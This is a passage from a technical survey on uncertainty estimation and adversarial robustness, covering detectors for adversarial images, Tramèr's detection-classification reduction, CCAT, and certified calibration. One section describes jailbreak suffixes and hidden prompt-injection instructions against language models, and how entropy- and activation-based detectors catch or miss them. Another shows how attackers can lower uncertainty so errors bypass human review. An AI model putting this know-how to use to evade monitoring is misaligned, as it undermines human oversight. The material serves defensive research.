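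But the method's target uncertainty is unrealistic near the data. With ten classes and a perturbation of 0.02, the target is a rise of 2.3 nats, the largest possible. A photograph of a cat still obviously shows a cat after such a change, so the model has learned all it needs to classify it. Standard adversarial training would require a confident "cat" on the same image. The two objectives therefore conflict within the ε-ball, where standard training favors smoothness and this method favors sensitivity. A user who rejected uncertain inputs would also reject many harmlessly altered images.

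The method may still detect unfamiliar inputs well, since high uncertainty just outside the data seems to spread to inputs much farther away. It also did better than ordinary training when Everett and colleagues perturbed unfamiliar images to lower the model's uncertainty, with scores of 0.53 to 1.00 compared with 0.50 to 0.70. However, their attack took a single step of the same kind used in training, and they left stronger attacks to later work.

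One can also search over models instead of inputs. In *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, Schweighofer and colleagues start from a trained network with weights w and look for other weights w̃ that fit the training data almost as well but give a very different prediction for the test input x:

$$\max_{\tilde w}\; D\big(p(y\mid x,w),\,p(y\mid x,\tilde w)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{train}}(\tilde w)\le L_{\text{train}}(w)+\gamma$$

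D measures the difference between the two predictions, and γ is the small increase in training loss that the search allows. Epistemic uncertainty is low if no such weights exist, because the data then determine the answer. If the search finds some, the data are consistent with more than one answer, even if every member of an ordinary ensemble agrees.

In the two-measurement example, adversarial training set $w_2$ to zero in both members, so their mutual information at (3, 50) was 0. A search over models starting from the same weights would find that $w_2=-0.1$ fits the unaltered training data equally well but reverses the prediction, and so would recover the uncertainty that adversarial training had hidden. This works only if the constraint uses the ordinary training loss. Under the adversarial loss, any nonzero $w_2$ gives a worse fit, so a strict limit on γ would rule out the alternative.

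The choice of loss depends partly on what counts as knowledge. Someone who is sure that changes smaller than ε never affect the label has good reason to exclude models that react to them, and adversarial training then adds real information near the training examples. That assumption does not justify certainty about a change of 50. The main practical drawback of the search is that it needs a new optimisation for every test input.

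### The missing experiment

One could test this directly by training ensembles with and without adversarial training on increasing amounts of data and comparing their mutual information. For example, one could leave lorries and ships out of CIFAR-10, then add 50, 500 and 5,000 photographs of lorries to the training set. If mutual information reflects missing knowledge, it should start high on test images of lorries and fall as more lorries are added, while staying high on images of ships.

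If the robust ensemble had low mutual information on lorries before it was trained on any, adversarial training would be making it underestimate its epistemic uncertainty. If its mutual information stayed high after training on 5,000 lorries, the disagreement between its members would mostly be due to randomness in training. If it separated known from unknown classes better than the ordinary ensemble at every stage, that would be the first good evidence that robust training makes epistemic uncertainty more realistic.

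Lower confidence can itself change mutual information, so a researcher comparing the two ensembles should match their average confidence by temperature scaling and also report the variance. Both ensembles should use the same distribution of starting weights. Some members should train on resampled data, since ordinary ensembles miss the uncertainty that comes from the choice of training examples. A range of perturbation budgets would also help, because Krumpl and colleagues got very different results at 0.5/255 and 8/255.

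With five networks per ensemble and four amounts of data, the basic version would take 40 networks. Sournac and colleagues trained nearly 300 for their benchmark, using three random seeds in every setting. The three networks in each setting already form a small robust ensemble, so measuring their disagreement on unfamiliar images would be a first step that takes little computation, though the comparison would still require ordinarily trained networks.

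## Can uncertainty flag adversarial inputs?

A misclassified adversarial example would do less harm if the model's uncertainty also rose, because the model could then decline to answer. Early experiments suggested that uncertainty does rise, but their attackers did not try to keep it low. Detection mostly fails when an attacker takes the detector into account. Adversarial training helps somewhat, because it makes confident errors harder to produce even for such an attacker.

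### Attackers unaware of the detector

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial examples lie off the surface formed by natural images, and they built a detector from two signals. One is a density, which measures how close an image's internal features are to those of training images with the predicted label t:

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} e^{-\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

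Here φ(x) stands for the activations in the network's last hidden layer, $X_t$ for the training images of class t, and σ for how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. If a network labels an altered 3 as an 8, the density should be low because the features are unlike those of real 8s. The other signal is the variance of the predictions over 50 dropout passes. It is meant to catch altered images whose features are close to those of real 8s, since their density may look normal.

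The table gives the share of attacked images on which each signal moved in the expected direction compared with the original image. The last two attacks change only a few pixels.

| Attack | MNIST, variance rose | MNIST, density fell | CIFAR-10, variance rose | CIFAR-10, density fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 92.2% | 95.6% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Iterative, stops when the answer changes | 99.2% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
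| Iterative, continues well beyond that | 60.7% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

A detector that combined both signals had an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on photographs of house numbers. The harmless images in these tests included noisy ones, which makes the result more impressive. But the detector learned from examples of the same attacks how to weigh the two signals, so the figures may be too optimistic for a new attack.

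When the attack on CIFAR-10 continued after the predicted class had changed, the dropout variance rose on only 4.0% of the images, as the table shows. This attack did not target the variance. It only kept raising the loss, which probably moved each image deep into a region where the network predicts the wrong class with high confidence. The density still detected these images, but variance alone would have missed nearly all of them.

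Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested four kinds of approximate Bayesian network on MNIST. They measured predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled predictions that differ from the most common answer. All three rose as a one-step attack became stronger, even though accuracy fell rapidly. Uncertainty responded to random noise in much the same way, which Rawat and colleagues took as a sign that the networks treat both kinds of image as far from the training data.

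That similarity is a problem for a detector, because most of the networks lost accuracy much more slowly under noise than under attack. An alarm based on uncertainty would therefore also flag many noisy digits that the network still reads correctly. The attack also took only one step, and the CIFAR-10 result of Feinman and colleagues shows that the effect can reverse when an attack takes more steps.

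### Why mutual information should work better

Smith and Gal explain why the dropout variance worked as well as it did. Summed over the classes c, the variance of M sampled predictions is the leading term in a series for the mutual information:

$$I \;\approx\; \sum_c \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,c}^2 \;-\; \bar p_c^{\,2}\Big)$$

For two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the right-hand side is 0.32, close to the true mutual information of 0.368. The approximation is worse near certainty. If the members give one class probabilities of 0.8 and 1.0, the right-hand side is 0.02, while the mutual information is 0.075.

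Smith and Gal blended pairs of digits in two ways to show that mutual information responds to unfamiliar images and not to ambiguous ones. Averaging the pixels of a 1 and a 7 gives two faint digits on top of each other, unlike anything in the training set. Blending them inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it, gives a plausible digit between a 1 and a 7. Over 3,000 random pairs, mutual information separated the two kinds of blend, while predictive entropy was high for both.

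They then used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer, and used dropout only there, with 20 passes per image. The harmless images were again a mix of clean and noisy ones. The table gives the results for the smaller of two perturbation budgets.

| Attack | Attacks that changed the answer | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
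|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 56% | 43% | 56% |
| Iterative | 90% | 7% | 73% |
| Iterative with momentum | 92% | 5% | 66% |

Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information gives a useful AUROC. But entropy's AUROC of 5% is also informative, because a detector that flagged images with unusually *low* entropy would have scored 95%, well above mutual information. Such a detector would be fragile, since it works only if the attack makes the model extremely confident, and it would also flag the clearest natural photographs. Still, these results depend heavily on the particular attack. Mutual information scored between 49% and 73% across all the tests, which would be too low for most uses even if attackers never adapted.

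The paper also says that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. But in its own table for cats and dogs, the iterative attack changed 90% of answers with dropout and 76% without. Feng and colleagues later found faults in these detection experiments, so none of the figures deserves much weight.

Smith and Gal blamed the weak results on dropout, whose uncertainty estimates had the same kind of holes as in Gal and Smith's experiments. They proposed averaging several dropout networks with different starting weights. This again covered some of the holes, but they left open whether it would also detect attacks better.

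### Attackers who know about the detector

None of these attacks was designed to keep uncertainty low. Adaptive attacks later defeated most such detectors. Smith and Gal call the method of Feinman and colleagues a partial exception, and *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) describes it as the most robust of ten defences.

There is also a general reason to expect detection to be hard. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) considers classifiers that can reject inputs. Such a classifier is a robust detector at distance ε for an image if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered copy within ε, either gives the right label or rejects. Tramèr proves that any such detector can be used to build a classifier that has no option to reject and is robust at distance ε/2.

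Suppose a detector is robust at 8/255 on a photograph of a cat, and an attacker changes the photograph by at most 4/255. The new classifier first runs the detector on the altered photograph. If the detector accepts it, the label must be "cat". If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of the altered photograph for one that the detector accepts. One must exist because the original photograph lies in that region. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, so the detector must label it "cat".

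The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. If a sender sends each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in a group of three but can correct only one.

The result also holds in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. The detector also rejects clean images near a class boundary, which lowers its accuracy on clean images. Both constructions are inefficient because they need an exhaustive search around each input, and nobody has a fast way to do this for large networks.

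### What the reduction rules out

Tramèr's theorem doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. People seem to classify slightly altered photographs without trouble, so robust classifiers presumably exist, and robust detectors with them. The theorem also doesn't restrict detectors that only need to catch careless attackers, since its definition of robustness requires detectors to handle every altered copy within ε. It doesn't apply to attacks such as stickers placed on an object either, because the usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. And because the classifier it constructs is so slow, fast robust detectors may be possible even if fast robust classifiers are not.

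The theorem matters because, empirically, robust classification seems to be limited more by data than by computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the errors appear on new ones. The theorem's construction needs no extra data, only a long search. If unlimited search doesn't otherwise make classifiers more robust, an excellent detector should be as surprising as an excellent robust classifier at half the perturbation budget. This argument is plausible, but it depends on a conjecture about what computation can achieve.

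Tramèr used the comparison to check 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied classifiers much more robust than the best at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to handle 75% of images correctly under ℓ2 perturbations of size 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that size. For the detector of Feinman and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 43% and 36%, a much smaller gap that is consistent with its relatively good resistance to attack. Robust classifiers have improved since, so some of the smaller gaps may no longer look suspicious.

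Defences with a mathematical proof can't overstate their robustness. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier guaranteed the right answer on 39% of images for perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector guaranteed either the right answer or a rejection on a similar share, 37%, for perturbations of up to 8/255.

The theorem gives some support to the view that good uncertainty estimates would make a model robust. A model that met Gal and Smith's conditions and answered confidently on clean test images would be a robust detector, so it would contain the information needed for robust classification at half the distance. But if uncertainty estimates that reliable are nearly as hard to obtain as robustness, they are unlikely to be a shortcut to it.

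### Training a network to lose confidence

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) still trains the network against attacks, but teaches it to become uncertain as an image moves in an adversarial direction. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) argue in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that ordinary adversarial training requires high confidence throughout the ε-ball but doesn't constrain the network's behavior beyond it, so adversarial examples often lie just outside. They hope that a network trained with CCAT will stay uncertain farther out, where it has never trained.

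For a perturbation δ of an image with label y, the target is a mixture of the right label and equal probabilities for all K classes:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1-\min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{10}$$

With ten classes, the target probability for the right class is 100% on the clean image, 41% when the perturbation is a tenth of the budget, and about 10% when it is half the budget or more. Half of each training batch consists of clean images, so the network still learns to be confident on those. In use, the network rejects any input on which its confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of the clean images it would have classified correctly.

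The networks were tested against seven attacks, several of them adapted to seek high confidence in a wrong answer. The table gives the error rate among accepted inputs for networks trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.03. The networks given standard adversarial training also trained on half clean and half attacked images, and they used the same rejection rule.

| Attack | House numbers, standard | House numbers, CCAT | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
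|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Up to ten pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

CCAT did much better against kinds of attack that neither network had seen, except for larger ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, where both failed almost completely. It also rejected every image that an attacker built from random noise, while the standard network accepted 75% of them on CIFAR-10. Two detectors that other researchers designed for ordinary networks had error rates of 94% and 99% on CIFAR-10 under attacks of the size used in training.

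The same paper contains a hint that these results were too good. On house numbers, the most successful single run of an attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image across all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. Doing the same for the standard network raised its error rate only from 52.1% to 56.0%. If the error rate keeps rising as an attacker makes more attempts, the true worst case may be much higher.

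*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) tested CCAT against stronger attacks, and it did worse than standard adversarial training with a confidence threshold. The first two columns of the table give the share of CIFAR-10 images that a method classifies correctly without an attack and either classifies correctly or rejects under attack. The last column also counts an image as a failure if the method rejects it after a perturbation of up to 5% of the attack budget.

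| Method | Attacks up to 8/255 | Attacks up to 16/255 | Up to 8/255, must answer after tiny changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 10.5% | 49.9% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 15.1% | 50.0% |
| CCAT | 27.7% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES, consistency check | 57.1% | 21.9% | 57.1% |

CCAT's score of zero in the last column follows from its design. On house numbers, its confidence threshold was about 0.6. Under the formula, the target for the right class drops below 0.6 once the perturbation exceeds 6% of the budget, so a network that learned its targets perfectly would reject almost any adversarial change, however small. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues made CCAT reject 99.3% of test images with a perturbation of at most 0.02, about 7% of its training budget. The usual metrics don't penalise this because they count rejecting any altered image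 as a success.

Whether such a rejection is reasonable depends on the use. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign avoids an error, but somebody may have to take over. The uncertainty is hard to call realistic, though, because the sign is still legible and the network was trained on many examples of it. CCAT lowers confidence near the data as a defense, much as the uncertainty training of Everett and colleagues does.

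### Rejecting errors on a robust network

Chen and colleagues propose the consistency check in the last row of the table. It searches a small region around each input for a change in a robustly trained network's prediction, and rejects the input if it finds one. This is an approximate, practical version of Tramèr's second construction, and its rejection score is a measure of robustness. It beats confidence on the same TRADES network, which suggests that distance to the decision boundary contains information that the class probabilities lack, at least under attack. The search slows each prediction by adding ten gradient steps on CIFAR-10.

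Their theorem for two classes shows the trade-off. Suppose the method rejects every input whose distance from a class boundary is at most a quarter of the budget. If the original classifier is robust on an image at three quarters of the budget, the new classifier answers correctly after any change of up to half the budget, and either answers correctly or rejects the image after larger changes up to the full budget. A wider rejection band would lower the robustness required of the original classifier, but only down to half the budget, and the method would reject images after smaller changes.

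Adversarial training also changes what a detector should look for. An ordinary network misclassifies almost every attacked image, so detecting attacks and detecting errors are the same task. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* that robust CIFAR-10 networks classify more than half of the attacked images correctly, so a perfect attack detector would reject many correct predictions. They argue for rejecting errors, whatever their cause.

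One test used a confidence threshold that rejects at most 5% of correct answers. On an ordinary ResNet-18 under a ten-step attack, rejection did not help: accuracy was 0.22% before it and 0.18% after. On a robust ResNet-18, rejection raised accuracy from 53.6% to 57.2%. This gain is modest, given that *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* found that a simple threshold detected gradient attacks on robust networks well. Many correct answers have low confidence under attack, so a threshold that keeps 95% of them must also accept most of the wrong ones.

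Pang and colleagues compare this with an ideal score, the probability that the network gives to the *true* label. Using that score would raise the robust network's accuracy to 88.8%, but the true label is unknown when the network is in use. They therefore train a small extra network to predict the score from the classifier's internal features. Under a 100-step attack, this raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 76.8% to 77.6%, so most of the gap to the ideal remains. The density score used by Feinman and colleagues did far worse on the robust network, with an AUROC of 58.8%. A signal that separates attacked images from clean ones on an ordinary network may therefore not separate errors from correct answers on a robust one.

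The choice of attack matters here as well. With the extra network, accuracy after rejection was 58.2% under the 100-step attack but 84.3% under AutoAttack. The reason is probably the same as in the benchmark of Sournac and colleagues: AutoAttack leaves an image unaltered when it can't change the answer.

### Improbable prompts

Attacks on language models change text instead of pixels. One kind appends a string of words, found by automated search, to a request that the model would normally refuse. Another hides instructions in a document or email that the model reads while doing a task. In both cases, a developer would like to use some measure of uncertainty to detect the attack before the model acts.

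The simplest candidate is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p over the text's tokens, so a text whose tokens each have a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Early automated attacks produced gibberish with a very high perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) says that a perplexity filter would probably work only against prompts that people can't read. It also says that the filter could raise false alarms, because code, web addresses and mathematics are naturally improbable too.

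Later attacks aim for fluent text, which perplexity fails to flag. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 attack prompts for each of six open chat models from 2023 and 2024, along with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have a similar spread of perplexity. On LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity had an AUROC of 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

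Their own detector uses the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token at each point in the prompt. An appended attack string often raises this entropy and keeps it high, even when the text as a whole isn't improbable. The detector takes the median and typical spread of the entropy over the developer's fixed instructions, expresses each later token's entropy $H_t$ as a standardised deviation $Z_t$ from that median, and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

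$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

Suppose the median entropy is 2 nats and the spread is 0.5. Tokens with entropies of 2.1, 1.8 and 2.0 give deviations of 0.2, −0.4 and 0, so the running total rises to 0.2 and then returns to 0. Ten tokens in a row at 2.75 nats add 1.5 each and bring it to 15. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold, and a sustained shift affects the total much more than a single surprising word does.

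On LLaMA-2-7B, this detector had an AUROC of 88%, and about 80% of its alarms occurred inside the attack string. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best version of perplexity over short stretches of text. On a test set that is half attacks, an F1 of 0.82 could mean catching 82% of attacks and flagging 18% of harmless prompts. At those rates, if only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 18,000 false alarms for every 82 attacks it caught.

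Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest a more realistic role for uncertainty: deciding which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier. In a test with mostly harmless traffic, this avoided 17% to 22% of the classifier calls without reducing detection. That is useful, but about four fifths of prompts still went to the classifier.

The attacks in this benchmark were designed to produce fluent text, and some were also designed to evade a safety classifier, but none were designed to keep the entropy steady. Perplexity therefore failed as a detector against attacks that took it into account. The 88% for entropy is comparable to the early results on images, because the attacks did not take that detector into account. The tests used standard chat models, so they do not show whether adversarial training would make attacks on language models easier to flag.

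Next-token entropy also differs from the image detectors' scores in being mostly aleatoric. Many words can follow "My favourite animal is the", and even a perfect model of English would spread its probability over them. A rise in this entropy can show that the text has changed character, but it doesn't measure the model's epistemic uncertainty.

### Uncertain answers and internal signals

The entropy of the answer is closer to the uncertainty that image classifiers report. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) measured it for models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Wrong captions and misleading reasoning in the prompt generally increased the entropy over the answer letters and lowered the probability of the right one. Some models, though, were closer to being "confidently misled", with the wrong answer simply replacing the right one.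 Corrective prompts restored the right answer but left entropy above its normal level. A threshold on answer entropy would therefore miss some successful manipulations and flag some correct answers.

Other detectors use the model's internal activations. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) computes a next-token prediction from each intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, and tracks how the entropy of these predictions changes over the prompt. It reports a characteristic pattern on adversarial prompts that is absent or reversed on harmless ones. The method needs no training.

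*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) instead trains a classifier on how signs of harmful intent develop from layer to layer, and reports false alarms in unusual detail. Across seven sets of harmless prompts and four models, the average false-alarm rate was between 1.1% and 1.4%. The classifier raised no false alarms on code or school mathematics, which perplexity filters can wrongly flag.

The rate was higher than average on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, at between 2.9% and 6.1%. Everyday chatbot requests probably resemble these instructions more than they resemble mathematics problems. None of the seven sets focuses on harmless questions that sound dangerous, which are likely to be the hardest cases. Even at 1.2%, a service that received one attack in 1,000 prompts would see about 12 false alarms for each attack. The classifier also learns what harmful requests look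 like, so its success is evidence that a model's internal activations reveal the content of a prompt, not that the model's uncertainty rises during an attack.

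## Attacks on the uncertainty estimate, and guarantees against them

If a system rejects uncertain answers and sends them to human reviewers, an attacker has a reason to tamper with the uncertainty estimate, and can do so without changing any answers. Lowering the uncertainty of wrong answers lets them bypass review, while raising the uncertainty of right answers can overwhelm reviewers with unnecessary checks. A hospital, for example, might order further tests for patients it had already diagnosed correctly.

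### Reversing the ranking without changing an answer

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that moves correctly classified images towards the class boundary without crossing it, and moves misclassified images away from it. Accuracy doesn't change, so someone who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack.

They measured the damage by the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all rejection thresholds. For an ImageNet network with 77.7% accuracy, this average was 6.9% before the attack. Accepting answers in random order would give 22.3%, the network's overall error rate e. The worst possible order, with every wrong answer ahead of every right one, gives

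$$e + e\ln\frac{1}{e} = 0.223 + 0.335 \approx 55.8\%$$

An attacker who knew the network's weights and could change each pixel by at most 0.005, or about 1.3/255, raised the average to 55.3%, which almost completely reversed the ranking. A user who accepted only the most confident fifth of the answers would have received almost only errors. An attacker who had no access to the weights and used other networks as stand-ins reached 18.5% with the same pixel limit.

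Ensembles were more robust than single models to very small changes. With a budget of 0.0005, the average error rate was 26.9% for a single ResNet-50 and 13.4% for an ensemble of ten. At 0.005, the rates were 55.5% and 51.1%, so most of this advantage was gone. The attacker's main practical obstacle is the need for the true labels, or for another model accurate enough to supply them.

Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that adversarial training gives no significant protection, but their figures are mixed. At a budget of 0.0005, an adversarially trained network had an average error rate of 14.5%, about half the ordinary network's 29.2%. At 0.005, the two were about equally bad. The adversarially trained network used AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training meant to improve recognition of ordinary images, so this is a weak test of the standard method.

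Measures of epistemic uncertainty are vulnerable too. When Galil and El-Yaniv ranked answers by the variance over ten dropout passes, their attack raised one network's average error rate from 12% to 62%. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues attacked four models that predict a Dirichlet distribution, including an evidential network. Their attacks could make familiar images look unfamiliar, or the reverse, and either change quickly ruined the models' ability to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers.

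Kopetzki and colleagues then tried several kinds of robust training and concluded that each model became robust on familiar images or on unfamiliar ones, but not on both. Some of this trade-off probably comes from the threshold that separates familiar from unfamiliar images. One adversarially trained model was provably stable and correct on 99.8% of familiar images and 0% of unfamiliar ones. At a different noise level in the test, the figures were 0% and 100%. A model that calls every image familiar is perfectly stable but useless. The models without robust training showed similar jumps between noise levels.

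### The uncertainty span

Ledda and colleagues measure vulnerability to both aims with a single number. The uncertainty span of an input is the gap between the highest and the lowest entropy that an attacker can reach within the budget:

$$\text{span}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} H[p(x+\delta)] \;-\; \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} H[p(x+\delta)]$$

Suppose an attacker can move the log-odds of a two-class prediction anywhere between 1 and 3. The probability of the predicted class then ranges from 73% to 95%, and the entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.19 nats as that probability rises. The attacker can't push the entropy outside this range, whether they are trying to raise it or lower it.

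They estimated the span for the 23 robust networks whose under-confidence on clean images they also measured, running a 150-step gradient search in each direction on 8,000 images per dataset. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Excluding the neural ODE, whose result they again mark as unreliable, the mean span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 nats.

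The spans are 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks look much worse in nats because the maximum is 6.9 with 1,000 classes and only 2.3 with ten. The table shows some of the networks. As before, a positive signed error means under-confidence.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Mean span (share of maximum) | Signed error, uncertainty raised | Signed error, clean | Signed error, uncertainty lowered |
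|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 52.5% | 0.34 (15%) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | 0.37 (16%) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.1% | 0.56 (24%) | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 49.3% | 0.82 (36%) | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.9% | 0.92 (40%) | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.5% | 1.35 (20%) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
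| ImageNet, Swin-B | 56.2% | 1.93 (28%) | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 26.2% | 2.03 (29%) | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.28 |

After the attack that lowers uncertainty, only nine of the 23 networks were over-confident. The attack affected the ImageNet ResNet-50 in the last row most, raising its average confidence from about 57% to 84% while its accuracy stayed at 56%.

For several other networks, this attack brought average confidence *closer* to accuracy. Swin-B's signed error, for example, fell from 0.19 to 0.01. The attack corrected the under-confidence caused by adversarial training, so the smaller error is doubtful evidence of robustness.

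### Is a separate defence unnecessary?

Ledda and colleagues conclude that users can rely on existing robust networks instead of building a special defence for the uncertainty estimate. One of their arguments is that, with two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so an attacker who can't change the predicted class can't push entropy to its maximum.

In binary classification, a guarantee that the predicted class stays the same within the ε-ball rules out only the entropy peak, where both classes have probability 50%. The network could still give the right class any probability between 51% and 99.9% within the ball, so its predictive entropy could vary by 0.685 nats out of a possible 0.693.

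Their other argument is that robust networks start with higher entropy, so an attacker must lower it more to make them confident. This counts under-confidence as a defence, but temperature scaling can produce any amount of under-confidence. In the two-class example, a temperature of 10 shrinks the log-odds to between 0.1 and 0.3, and the span falls from 0.39 to 0.01 nats. The order of any set of predictions by uncertainty, attacked or not, stays the same, so a user who rejects the most uncertain tenth would be no safer.

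The results suggest that this matters in practice. The ResNet-18 in the table has the narrowest reliable span on CIFAR-10, but it has one of the lowest robust accuracies and is the most under-confident on clean images. Ledda and colleagues see a slight correlation between robust accuracy and narrow spans, and acknowledge that this network's high entropy may explain its high ranking. Their figures for the 14 reliable CIFAR-10 networks give narrow spans a rank correlation of 0.44 with high robust accuracy and 0.84 with under-confidence on clean images. On ImageNet the two correlations are about equal (0.55 and 0.58), but eight networks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

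A fairer comparison of spans would first rescale every network to the same average confidence, and would include ordinary networks, which Ledda and colleagues left out of this test. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) does compare ordinary and robust training, using a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions. None of its attacks changes an answer, and the attack budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

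| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 20.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Raise confidence in every answer | 5.2% | 11.9% | 23.7% | 0.9% |
| Lower confidence in every answer | 11.9% | 25.6% | 25.2% | 13.5% |
| Lower the true label's probability | 18.8% | 23.5% | 47.2% | 11.6% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training protected calibration well. The worst of these attacks left the robust network with a calibration error of 13.5%, compared with 47.2% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the robust network's calibration error changed less under attack but was higher than the ordinary network's in every case, because the robust network was very under-confident even before the attacks. Raising its confidence nearly halved its calibration error.

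Adversarial training is therefore a partial defence. It limits how much an attacker can change a network's confidence, which helps anyone who sets a threshold on it. But it doesn't ensure that the confidence is accurate before or after the attack. The attacks on unfamiliar images described earlier still lowered robust networks' detection scores substantially. These results cover only the confidence or entropy of single networks.

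### Certified calibration

An attack that fails to damage calibration may have been too weak. Emde and colleagues instead look for an upper limit on how much any attack within a given ℓ2 radius could damage calibration.

The guarantees start from a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the network's predictions on them. A small change to the input hardly affects the collection of noisy copies, so existing theory gives, for each input, a radius within which the answer can't change, and a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$ on the confidence. Because the noise is sampled, these limits hold with high probability rather than certainty.

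The worst case is easy to find for the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The attacker pushes confidence down to its lower limit on right answers and up to its upper limit on wrong ones:

$$\text{worst Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\Big]$$

The same strategy can fail for ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose ten predictions, eight of them right, all have a confidence of 0.85, and an attacker can move each one to anywhere between 0.82 and 0.88. With bins of width 0.1, they all stay in the same bin, and the ECE starts at 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05. Lowering the right answers to 0.82 and raising the wrong ones to 0.88 gives the worst Brier score, but it reduces the ECE to 0.032. Raising all ten to 0.88 gives the maximum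 ECE, 0.08.

In general, finding the worst ECE means choosing a bin for each prediction and a confidence within that bin. Emde and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem with both yes-or-no and continuous choices, and solve it approximately. Their solver found calibration errors up to about 0.2 higher than a gradient-based search did. But an approximate solver can miss the maximum, so the result is an estimate of the worst ECE. Only the Brier bound is exact, given the limits on confidence.

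Both calculations also leave out every prediction that could change within the radius. At a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, even the best smoothed networks were provably right on only about 35% to 38% of images. That radius isn't especially large, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7.

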